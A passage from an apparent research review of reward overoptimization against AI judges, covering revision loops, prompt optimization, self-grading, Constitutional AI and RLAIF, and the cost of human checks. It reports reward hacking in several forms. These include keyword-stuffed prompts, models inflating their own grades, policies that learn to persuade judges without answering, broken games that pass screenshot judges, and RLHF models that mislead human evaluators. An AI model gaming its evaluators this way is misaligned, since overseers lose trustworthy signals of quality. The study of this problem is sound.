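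Selecting versions by the judge's score didn't undo it either. On the financial tables, the version the judge scored highest out of the eight was on average worse than the first, whichever way Kim broke ties. Part of the disagreement is about convention, since the judge preferred merged header cells where the answer key had ordinary ones. The average loss was also much smaller or absent when Kim later repeated the unguided revisions.

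The essay loop also forced rewriting. Its instructions required the judge to suggest changes even to a good essay, and the author to make a real edit every time. The inflated scores may therefore come from the conversation, and the late drop in quality from the compulsory editing.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with and without a judge's feedback, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to draft patents from technical reports. The judge, which was separate from the drafting model, scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities. At the model's fastest setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 by the fourth round with feedback and to 6.33 without it. At a slower setting with more reasoning, it rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with feedback and to 6.73 without it. Much of the improvement in the judge's scores therefore didn't depend on its feedback.

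One patent attorney graded 22 of the drafts, too few to trace human scores across the rounds. The judge's overall scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, and the correlation between the two was 0.72. On individual items, the correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects, and 0.04 for how well the draft would withstand an examiner's objections. With 22 drafts, neither of the two low correlations differs significantly from zero. A rise in the judge's claims score is therefore weak evidence that a patent attorney would like the claims better.

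Revision against a biased judge can still produce work that people prefer. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with DeepSeek models as authors and reviewers. Papers that averaged below 6 out of 10 went back for revision, for up to six rounds. Some of the rise in the reviewers' scores would have occurred anyway, because a paper with an unluckily low first score tends to score higher the second time. But human evaluators also found that the revisions improved the papers. The same model reviewers scored model-written papers well above human-written ones on the same topics, a preference that the human evaluators did not share.

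The quality of the first drafts probably explains some of the difference between these results. Li and colleagues revised papers that had just failed review, which left plenty to fix. In a smaller test on 100 tables, Kim tried other models as the generator. The loop raised the score by about 0.09 for a model whose first outputs were poor and lowered it by about 0.06 for one whose first outputs were good.

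### Optimizing a prompt against a judge

Developers can also revise the prompt a model follows on every later task. A second model, the optimizer, rewrites the prompt, and the system keeps versions that score well. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops on AI agents that review contracts and code.

One of the judges checked whether an agent's reason for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's written reason. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer was not told this, but it exploited the weakness by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defective clauses did not change. The gold standard is human judgment, since human contract reviewers supplied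 the labels for these tasks, but it covers whether a clause was defective and not the quality of the explanation.

That distinction leaves some doubt about what the jump means. Wahi also reports that a judge of this kind failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. If such false rejections were common, the original 23.1% was too low, and some of the increase came from good explanations that now contained the expected phrases. The unchanged precision shows that the agent had not become better at finding defects, but not which pass rate was closer to the truth. Each of these test suites also has fewer than 20 cases.

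Wahi's follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), treats the episode as evidence of exploitation but not as a full overoptimization curve. It also points out that an exploit in a shared prompt, unlike one in a single revised essay, affects every later case, although a developer can read the prompt, spot the boilerplate and restore the old version. A one-line edit to a prompt can change a model's behavior more than a page-long edit does.

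Prompt optimization sometimes raises scores by changing more than vocabulary. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) optimized prompts for Swiss law exam questions over six rounds, using either a lenient or a strict judge. Scores on 2,541 new questions rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. The gains carried over to the judge not used in the optimization, which serves here as a gold judge. In one case, a prompt optimized for the lenient judge raised the strict judge's score by 12 points, twice as much as a prompt optimized for the strict judge did.

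This transfer can't be explained by a trick that works on only one judge's keywords, but a bias that both judges share could explain it. The team read ten of the answers whose scores had improved most and found them more detailed and legally plausible. All were longer than before, and neither judge penalized the length. Ten answers chosen for their large gains can't show whether lawyers would generally prefer the new answers.

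### Calibrating the judge

The obvious response to an exploitable judge is to improve it. Wahi tried this with a different judge, which rated code repositories from 1 to 5, by revising its prompt over six rounds and comparing its ratings with reference labels for 54 repositories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
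| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of improving the instructions achieved almost nothing. The sixth round kept the same rubric but had the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model produces text in order, so a score written first can't depend on the reasons that follow, and those reasons become a justification for it.

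Wahi concludes that constraining a judge's output works better than advising it on what to value. The evidence is a gain of five repositories over round 5 and three over the original prompt, in single runs with models from one family. Having the judge give reasons before scores does not prevent inflation in a loop, since the judge used by Pan and colleagues already did this and its scores still inflated.

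Experts rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model that Wahi's team had tuned to match those experts labeled the other 39, so the gold standard for most of the set is another model's output. While tuning the judge on a subset of 15 repositories, the team reported 80% exact agreement with human labels, compared with 52% on all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If those 15 are the ones the experts rated, the change of labeler may also have contributed, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

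### Models that set their own reward

In the extreme case, the policy writes the score that it receives. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Unlike the other experiments in this section, theirs updated the model's weights, through a small set of added parameters. Each run lasted 500 rounds and rewarded the model in one of three ways:

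- **Control:** the model answers, and its reward is the true score.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself, but its reward is still the true score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and then grades itself, and that grade is its reward.

No human raters took part. For single-digit arithmetic and for labeling film reviews as positive or negative, true quality was measured by whether the answer was correct. For one-sentence summaries of news articles, it was measured by ROUGE, a word-overlap metric that Stiennon and colleagues had found to be a poor target for optimization.

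Under Selfgrade, a top grade earns the maximum reward regardless of the answer, so a model that learns this gains nothing more by improving its answers. On summarization, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average self-grade minus the average true score. Inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries but about 0.20 on film reviews. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades and still got 75% of the answers right.

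Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their scores more readily when a task is ambiguous. Some of the difference between arithmetic and summarization comes from the scale of the true scores. Grades stop at 1, so a model that gets 75% of its sums right can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.25. A decent one-sentence summary may share few words with the reference and score 0.20 on ROUGE, which leaves room for inflation of 0.80 even if the summary is no worse than before.

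The Honest runs help to separate these effects because the models' self-grades did not affect their reward. Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55 in those runs. Some of that may be overconfidence, and some may be ROUGE undervaluing good summaries. Control over the reward added the remaining 0.37 or so. On arithmetic and film reviews, the Honest models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves slightly too low.

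Letting a model choose its own grade is cruder than asking a judge to assess an answer, because the grade need not depend on the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses self-play to train a model on its own verdicts. There the grade still depends on the answer, so the policy can get an undeserved grade only by finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

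## Human checks on models trained with AI feedback

Several teams have trained policies on a judge's grades or labels and then asked people to rate the results. Most of these checks, like AlpacaFarm's, cover a single checkpoint, so they can't show whether the policy was still improving or already past its peak. With the constants used earlier to illustrate the reinforcement-learning law, the gold score is 1.31 above its starting value both at 4 nats, before the peak, and at about 12 nats, after it. To tell these cases apart, people would need to rate several checkpoints from one run.

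### Constitutional AI's snapshots

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment at Anthropic, collected human ratings of assistants trained with AI feedback. The assistants had up to 52 billion parameters and were trained without human labels for harmfulness. Instead, a feedback model read two responses to a provocative or dangerous request, together with one of 16 written principles, and picked the response that fit the principle better. The team mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a scalar reward model on both. This reward model was the proxy, and only its harmlessness labels came from a language-model judge.

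Crowdworkers supplied the gold standard. Each worker wrote the human side of a conversation and, at every turn, chose between responses from two models. The team converted these choices into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The workers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots from several runs and model sizes. With two snapshots in each comparison, the average snapshot appeared in about 680 harmlessness comparisons. Its harmlessness rating therefore has a standard error of at least 13 points, so the rating is precise enough to detect a large fall but not a small one.

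The late-training decline in harmlessness ratings that Bai and colleagues report occurred in the two policies trained only on human labels. One learned from helpfulness labels alone and probably became more willing to assist with dangerous requests. The other learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. For the harmlessness labels, the team had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. The workers who rated the snapshots had new instructions to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Further training on the old labels therefore moved this policy away from what the new instructions favored.

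A second measure supports this explanation. The team also trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4. By that score, the policy trained on both kinds of human label became progressively less harmful. The policy's curve therefore turns down under one gold standard but not the other, although both derive from human ratings.

With too much training, the policies trained on AI feedback responded too harshly to harmful requests or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. In one example, the assistant rejects the idea that white people are superior and then tells the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, and it is good evidence that a policy can exploit a judge's labels. But they noticed it by reading outputs and don't tie it to a training step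 or to a drop in the crowdworkers' ratings, so it doesn't show when overoptimization began.

Some remedies changed the preference labels. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, the preference probabilities it gave were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them learned more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. This may be because the policy then gains much less reward by going to extremes. A reward model that fits a preference probability p exactly gives the two responses scores that differ by log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 when p is 99% and only 0.4 when p is 60%.

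### Human win rates at the end of training

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their policies were small versions of Google's PaLM 2. In most runs, a PaLM 2 judge labeled pairs of responses, and the team trained a scalar reward model on the labels.

In other runs the judge's grade was itself the reward. The judge rated a single response from 1 to 10, and the team averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each:

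score = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10.

They then rescaled the average to lie between −1 and 1. Because the average can take any value in that range, it largely avoids the ties that whole-number grades produce.

The gold standard was human preference, with three raters for each item. For summaries of Reddit posts, people compared each policy with the fine-tuned starting model:

| Source of the reward | Human win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
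|---|---|---|
| Reward model, human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Reward model, large judge's labels | 71% | 59% |
| Reward model, small judge's labels | 68% | 59% |
| Small judge's grades, used directly | 74% | 65% |

The adjustment estimates what the win rate would be if both summaries were equally long. It removes roughly half of the advantage in most rows, so length, or something correlated with it, explains much of the raters' preference. In a head-to-head comparison, raters still preferred summaries from the policy trained with direct grading to those from the policy trained with the small judge's reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after the adjustment. For helpful dialogue, the policy trained with direct grading beat the starting model 66% of the time. The judge in that test was the starting model itself, so the policy improved by training on grades from the model it started from.

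The small judge would have looked like a bad choice beforehand, because it agreed with human preferences on only 63% of summary pairs, compared with 78% for the large one. It also chose the same position 56% of the time when the team swapped the order of the two summaries. This position bias doesn't affect a judge that grades one summary at a time, which may help explain the result. Similarly, a reward model trained on labels from a simple prompt matched held-out human preferences better than one trained on labels from a detailed prompt (77.9% against 74.2%), yet human raters preferred the policy trained against the detailed-prompt model.

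Human raters saw only one checkpoint per run. To choose it, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints with high rewards, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their answers with the starting model's, and read roughly a dozen examples. They sent the best of the four to the raters. If a run had deteriorated in its last epochs, the raters would probably not have seen the worse checkpoints.

Policies trained on either kind of feedback often ended their summaries with extra periods or spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and used a script to delete these before the raters saw the summaries. This is reasonable for comparing content, but the human win rate therefore reflects the policy and the script together. Several summaries from the AI-feedback policy still ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original post had not asked that. A blind rating of 70 examples found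 no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence between the two kinds of feedback.

A judge can also change during training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B grade its own responses, trained it on the resulting preferences, and repeated the cycle for three iterations. They reported that the model improved at following instructions and at judging. Part of their evidence came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a GPT-4 judge as the gold standard.

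If the model's judging improves with each iteration, the proxy might stay reliable as the policy optimizes against it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested this by measuring the model's agreement with human preferences over four iterations. In a version of the method with length control, agreement was 63%, 64%, 60% and 61%. In a variant that also trained the model's judging, it rose from 58% to 67%, then fell to 63% in the last two iterations. Both peaked at the second iteration, though the later changes were only a few points. The test measured only the model's judging, and people did not rate the policy's answers.

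Policies trained this way also seem to stop improving early. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 policy trained on a judge's preferences had length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over three iterations. The gold standard is again a judge. The paper suggests that the final drop came from reusing the same prompts in every iteration. If so, the drop would be due as much to overfitting to those prompts as to exploiting the judge.

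### Recent spot checks

Most human checks of newer models are small. Their results are easy to misread because a language-model judge and a human rater can disagree for reasons unrelated to optimization.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rewards that came largely from a Qwen3.5 judge. Four other judges and three people then compared its answers with the starting model's on 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The people were non-experts whom the team recruited internally.

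| Rater | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% | 72.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 73.7% |
| Human majority | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 71.0% |

When each tie counts as half a win, the trained policy's win rate is 71.0% with human raters, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, and all four judges fall within roughly one standard error of that figure. The judges recorded 6 to 11 points more wins for the trained policy than people did (first column), but they also recorded more losses. Among the comparisons with a winner, people chose the trained policy 85% of the time and the judges 77% to 81%.

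Most of the disagreement is therefore about when to call a tie. The three people also differed on this, with tie rates of 34%, 39% and 47%. The judges' ties had a different meaning, because each judge saw every pair in both orders and Weng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. The check supports the claim that training helped, but it covers only the end of a run.

GPT-5-nano, the judge in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, nearly matched the two human raters' overall win rates but agreed with each of them on only about 75% of comparisons. Some agreement is expected by chance. Two raters who each favor the policy 70% of the time and choose independently would still agree on 58% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge's kappa with each rater was 0.45, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the raters' kappa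 with each other was 0.53.

The proxy was a scalar reward model, and GPT-5-nano served only as an evaluator. In the ordinary PPO run, the win rate judged by GPT-5-nano began to fall after about 10,000 steps while the proxy score kept rising. The human raters saw answers only from a different run, which used the same 2-billion-parameter model with a modified reward and improved steadily according to GPT-5-nano. Their ratings support GPT-5-nano's judgments on that run, but leave open whether people would have placed the decline in the ordinary run at the same step.

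A much larger gap appears in *CogEvol* (2026), a company's report on models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. On 128 pages, the automated reward averaged 0.54 and human ratings averaged 0.25, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *CogEvol* attributes the gap to the human rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. Overoptimization may not explain the gap, since half of the pages came from a small model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

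The paper also shows that a judge's average score can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. When the team rewrote the prompt to describe what each grade required, the average grade for scientific correctness on the same 500 pages fell from 4.88 to 3.54 out of 5. A constant gap between a judge's scores and people's can therefore come from wording alone, unlike a gap that widens during training.

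*CogEvol* does document reward exploitation in a different experiment. An earlier version of the reward used judges that looked at screenshots, and the policy learned to produce educational games that looked good but did not work. The team added a program that operates each page's controls, and gave zero to pages that failed outright. Under the new reward, the old policy's games averaged 18.8 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for a policy trained on that reward. On games where scores dropped 36 points under the new reward, they had dropped only about 10 under the screenshot-based one. Both comparisons use the new automated reward as the gold standard.

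People then tested pages by hand and found 6 of 24 unusable before the fix and 3 of 30 after it. That difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 10, so on its own it would be weak evidence. The testers also found faults that neither version of the reward penalized, such as pages that mixed languages, and these persisted after the fix.

In the last of these checks, the judges were too lenient. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small models with GRPO for 300 steps. A Llama judge set the reward by predicting how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users wanted encouragement for something unwise or agreement with their politics. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how far each response went along with these wishes.

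The three authors rated 150 responses, most of them from the later part of training. GPT-4.1 mini's rankings agreed with the human ratings about as well as one person's did. Its rank correlation with the average of two raters was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the third rater. But on a harm scale from 1 to 5, it gave lower average scores than people did in a therapy setting (1.7 compared with 2.1) and a general advice setting (2.5 compared with 3.3). The averages were nearly equal on political questions.

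Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a constant error of this kind cancels out, because their main measure subtracts the harm score for ordinary users from the score for users who want encouragement. That is plausible, but only 8 of the 150 responses in their sample were to ordinary users, too few to show whether the judge is equally lenient with both groups. The judge's leniency may also change during training. If it grows as responses become more harmful, the judge's scores will understate how steeply harm rises.

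### What a human curve would cost

Statistical noise is one reason that full human curves are rare. Suppose people prefer an early checkpoint to some fixed baseline 55% of the time and a later checkpoint 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 comparisons.

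At AlpacaFarm's price of $300 per 1,000 comparisons, that is about $470 per checkpoint, or $4,700 for a curve with ten points. AlpacaFarm's 805 comparisons per model would detect such a fall only about half the time. Detecting a smaller fall, from 52% to 50%, would take about 9,800 comparisons per checkpoint, or $2,900.

Testing many checkpoints also raises the chance of a false alarm. An experimenter who compares nine later checkpoints with one early checkpoint and applies the Bonferroni correction needs about 2,600 comparisons per checkpoint to detect the five-point fall, instead of 1,560.

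These sums are small compared with the cost of a large training run, so money is only part of the explanation. A curve describes one judge, one prompt and one set of training settings, and changing any of them requires new ratings. Expert raters also cost more than crowdworkers. A developer who needs one good checkpoint has little reason to pay for ratings of the bad ones. Lee and colleagues collected about 18,000 ratings but used them to compare training methods, not stages of training.

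If the main question is whether quality fell, it is cheaper to have people compare the two checkpoints directly. Under the usual model of pairwise preferences, a policy that ties with the baseline should win 45% of comparisons against one that beats the baseline 55% of the time. Distinguishing 45% from 50% takes about 780 comparisons, which cost roughly $235. Comparing each checkpoint with the baseline instead takes 3,120 comparisons for the same pair, because both measurements add noise. A developer could use a judge to find the checkpoint where quality seems to peak and then pay people to compare it with the final one.

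### Errors in the human gold standard

Even with ample funding, a curve built from human ratings measures only what the raters can notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people had a few minutes to check answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false-positive rate rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

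An increase of that size can produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose a policy answers half of the questions correctly, and raters accept 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 65% of its answers overall. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 64% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 77%. A curve that uses these raters as the gold standard would rise even though accuracy against an answer key stayed at 50%.

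A judge that agreed perfectly with such raters would make the same mistakes, so high agreement with people is weaker evidence that a judge is good on tasks where people are easy to fool. Raters with more time and expertise should do better. For uses such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend using human experts trained to apply strict rating policies as the gold standard, which would make each point on the curve even more expensive.

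## Fine-tuned judges tested against a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) plotted full overoptimization curves for language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a gold judge in place of human raters. They kept the synthetic design of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold model also labels the proxy's training data, but used language-model judges as both proxy and gold. They wanted to know whether a judge that reasons before scoring is a better proxy than one that scores immediately.

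### The judges and the policies

The gold standard is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read its reasoning and train other models on it. They avoided judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family because their proxies were all Qwen3 models. The gold judge scored answers from Tulu 3, a public preference dataset, on a scale from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples, with answers from a pool of existing models.

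Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters became non-reasoning judges, which learned to output the gold judge's score and nothing else. The three smaller sizes also became reasoning judges, in two stages. In the first, called distillation, the judge learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. In the second, it trained with GRPO on the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

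where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the judge's own. An invalid score earned −1. The second stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies trained with GRPO on about 117,000 other prompts for up to 1,200 steps, though a few curves extend to 1,500. The reward was the judge's probability-weighted average score, as in Lee and colleagues' direct-grading runs. The training judge and gpt-oss-120b both periodically graded the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

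The team instructed the judges, including the gold judge, to give very poor marks to answers crafted to earn a high score. It added this rule because policies in preliminary runs had learned to write such answers.

### Judges that score without reasoning

With non-reasoning judges, the gold score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling for all four judge sizes and all three policies. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models had for Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

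The paper plots these curves but does not list their peak values. The gold score axis ends at 7, so no policy's gold score came near the 9 it received from its own judge. Because the horizontal axis shows training steps rather than KL divergence, the peaks cannot be compared directly with those in the 2022 experiments.

Even tiny differences in the judge's scores can keep changing the policy after the training score has levelled off at 9, because the version of GRPO used here scales the scores in each group of eight answers by their standard deviation. If four answers score 8.99 and four score 8.97, the better four are reinforced as strongly as they would be if the scores were 7 and 3.

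Liu and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was a KL penalty. With the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, they compared penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty, and the gold score declined similarly in every case. A large enough weight would prevent the decline by keeping the policy from changing at all, but none of these was large enough. Coste and colleagues succeeded with a weight of 0.2, twice the largest tested here. The two studies used different rewards and training methods, however, so their weights are hard to compare.

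The second remedy was a rubric for each instruction, written by the gold judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge received the rubrics both while learning to score and while rewarding the policies. They brought its scores closer to the gold judge's on a fixed test set, but the policies still exploited it, and their gold scores fell much as before.

### Judges that reason first

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, all three policies again approached the maximum training score, but this time the gold score kept rising too. It rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. By the usual definition, these runs show no overoptimization.

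The researchers read about 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it had learned to persuade judges without answering the request. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, their judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, scoring about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing.

Steady training could produce the late acceleration without a sudden discovery, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy after enough exploration. In an invented example, one kind of answer starts out as 1 in 10,000 and training raises its odds by 1% per step. It makes up 10% of the policy's answers after about 700 steps and 90% after about 1,150. A habit that training steadily rewards will typically look negligible for hundreds of steps before it becomes common, so a developer who reads a few dozen outputs at step 400 would probably see nothing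 wrong.

Reasoning alone did not keep the gold score high. The gold score peaked higher and fell less severely with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B judge, which reasoned but was not fine-tuned, quickly gave its policies higher scores, but their gold scores showed only limited improvement.

### What the rising curves depended on

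Three further experiments varied the judge's training or its form of output. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned before scoring, using only reinforcement learning and no distillation of the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges reached high training scores but low gold scores, like policies trained against non-reasoning judges.

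The second experiment varied the length of the reasoning. The team ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort and distilled each version into an 8-billion-parameter judge. These judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning on average, and their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. The low-effort judge gave high scores soonest, and its policies declined most under the gold standard. The medium-effort judge trained stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than the high-effort judge's. The low-effort judge also had less training data, about 125,000 examples compared with 165,000 for medium, because the team kept only examples on which the gold judge's score matched its high-effort score.

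The third experiment replaced scores with pairwise comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter judge compared each of the eight answers in a group with the other seven, and each answer's reward was its win rate. The average win rate within a group is always 50%, so the team measured the Llama policy's progress by comparing its answers with GPT-4o's. The gold judge's preference for the policy held up when the training judge reasoned and collapsed when it did not. But the policy trained with the reasoning judge had again learned to manipulate judges. Comparing all 28 pairs in a group made training take about six times as long as with single scores, so the team ran this experiment with only one policy.

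Across the experiments with single scores, agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide to the outcome. Liu and colleagues measured it on 738 test examples with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold score as training continued |
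|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 4B, non-reasoning | 87.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Between low and high effort |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 85.5 | Fell, but less severely |
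| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 1.7B, non-reasoning | 83.5 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Fell |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a decline, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, eighth on the list, did not. The differences in agreement are also small in practice. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an alpha of 88 corresponds to a typical error of 1.2 points and an alpha of 86 to one of 1.3. (For the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a chart in the paper gives 88.7 but two tables give 89.3.)

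A fixed test set misses the outputs that matter for overoptimization because ordinary models almost never write them. Suppose the judge overrates by 8 points the kind of answer considered earlier, which again makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers. A sample of 738 ordinary answers has a 93% chance of containing none. A policy that writes only this kind of answer, in the same relative proportions as the original model, has a KL divergence from that model of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, and the judge overrates all of its answers by 8 points.

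A judge with good test accuracy can also fail by giving rewards that are too uniform. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge with strong accuracy on a fixed set gave nearly the same reward to all four answers in each of eight groups sampled at step 800. The best policy was trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose rewards varied more. The paper used GPT-4o as the gold standard.

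In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, however, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) usually found that non-reasoning judges outperformed reasoning judges in creative writing, again with a judge as the gold standard.

### How a shared weakness hides overoptimization

AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 curve also never fell, which could mean that the policy had improved or that it had exploited errors its proxy shared with the gold judge. In at least one run, Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did exploit such errors. Its gold score rose very high, although a person who wanted an answer would have had no reason to prefer its outputs.

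To see how this happens, suppose that a person would give the starting policy's answers 6 out of 9, and that both judges agree. The policy can then change in three ways that raise its training score to 9:

| Policy | Human score | Training judge | Gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Writes better answers | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Exploits an error that only the training judge makes | 1 | 9 | 1 |
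| Exploits an error that both judges make | 1 | 9 | 9 |

An experimenter without human ratings sees only the last two columns, where a policy that exploits an error both judges make looks the same as a policy that writes better answers. The overoptimization curve turns down only when the policy exploits an error that the gold judge does not make.

In symbols, let q be the quality that a person would perceive, c an error common to both judges, and e the additional error of each judge:

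training score = q + c + e₁,
gold score = q + c + e₂.

The difference between the two scores is e₁ − e₂, so c cancels. Comparing the scores therefore gives no information about c, no matter how many checkpoints the experimenter plots or how many answers the gold judge scores at each one. The gold score can rise while quality falls if c grows faster than q shrinks.

Making the training judge a closer copy of the gold judge reduces e₁ − e₂ but does not change c, the error they share. The policy can then raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting the shared error. Optimization favors whichever is easier to find, and a policy with 8 billion parameters may run out of ways to improve its answers before it runs out of ways to exploit the error. A closer copy therefore makes the curve show less overoptimization, even if the answers are no better for human readers.

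This gives the ablations a second interpretation. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective reasoning judge, and suggest that detailed supervision of the judging process matters more than supervision of the score alone. A judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may be better at assessing quality, but it may also learn the reasoning that leads gpt-oss-120b to accept bad answers. Judges trained without distillation, or with very short reasoning, would make more errors that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share. Policies trained against them would exploit those errors first, and the gold score would fall.

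Both explanations predict the same results, and both could be partly true. The slow rise before step 700 may reflect real improvement, with exploitation taking over later. Scores from gpt-oss-120b can't distinguish between them, because its own judgment is in question. It also failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target that pattern.

A fall in the gold score is easier to interpret than a rise. When the training judge gives a policy 9 and gpt-oss-120b gives it a very low score, at least one of them is badly wrong. It is more likely to be the training judge, because hundreds of training steps have rewarded the policy for exploiting that judge's mistakes. Human raters could still agree with the training judge, but for the non-reasoning judges the decline is probably real, though its exact timing is less certain.

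If we define the gold score as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did, the reasoning judges succeeded. A problem arises only when someone treats the gold judge's scores as evidence about human preferences.

### Would a different gold judge have noticed?

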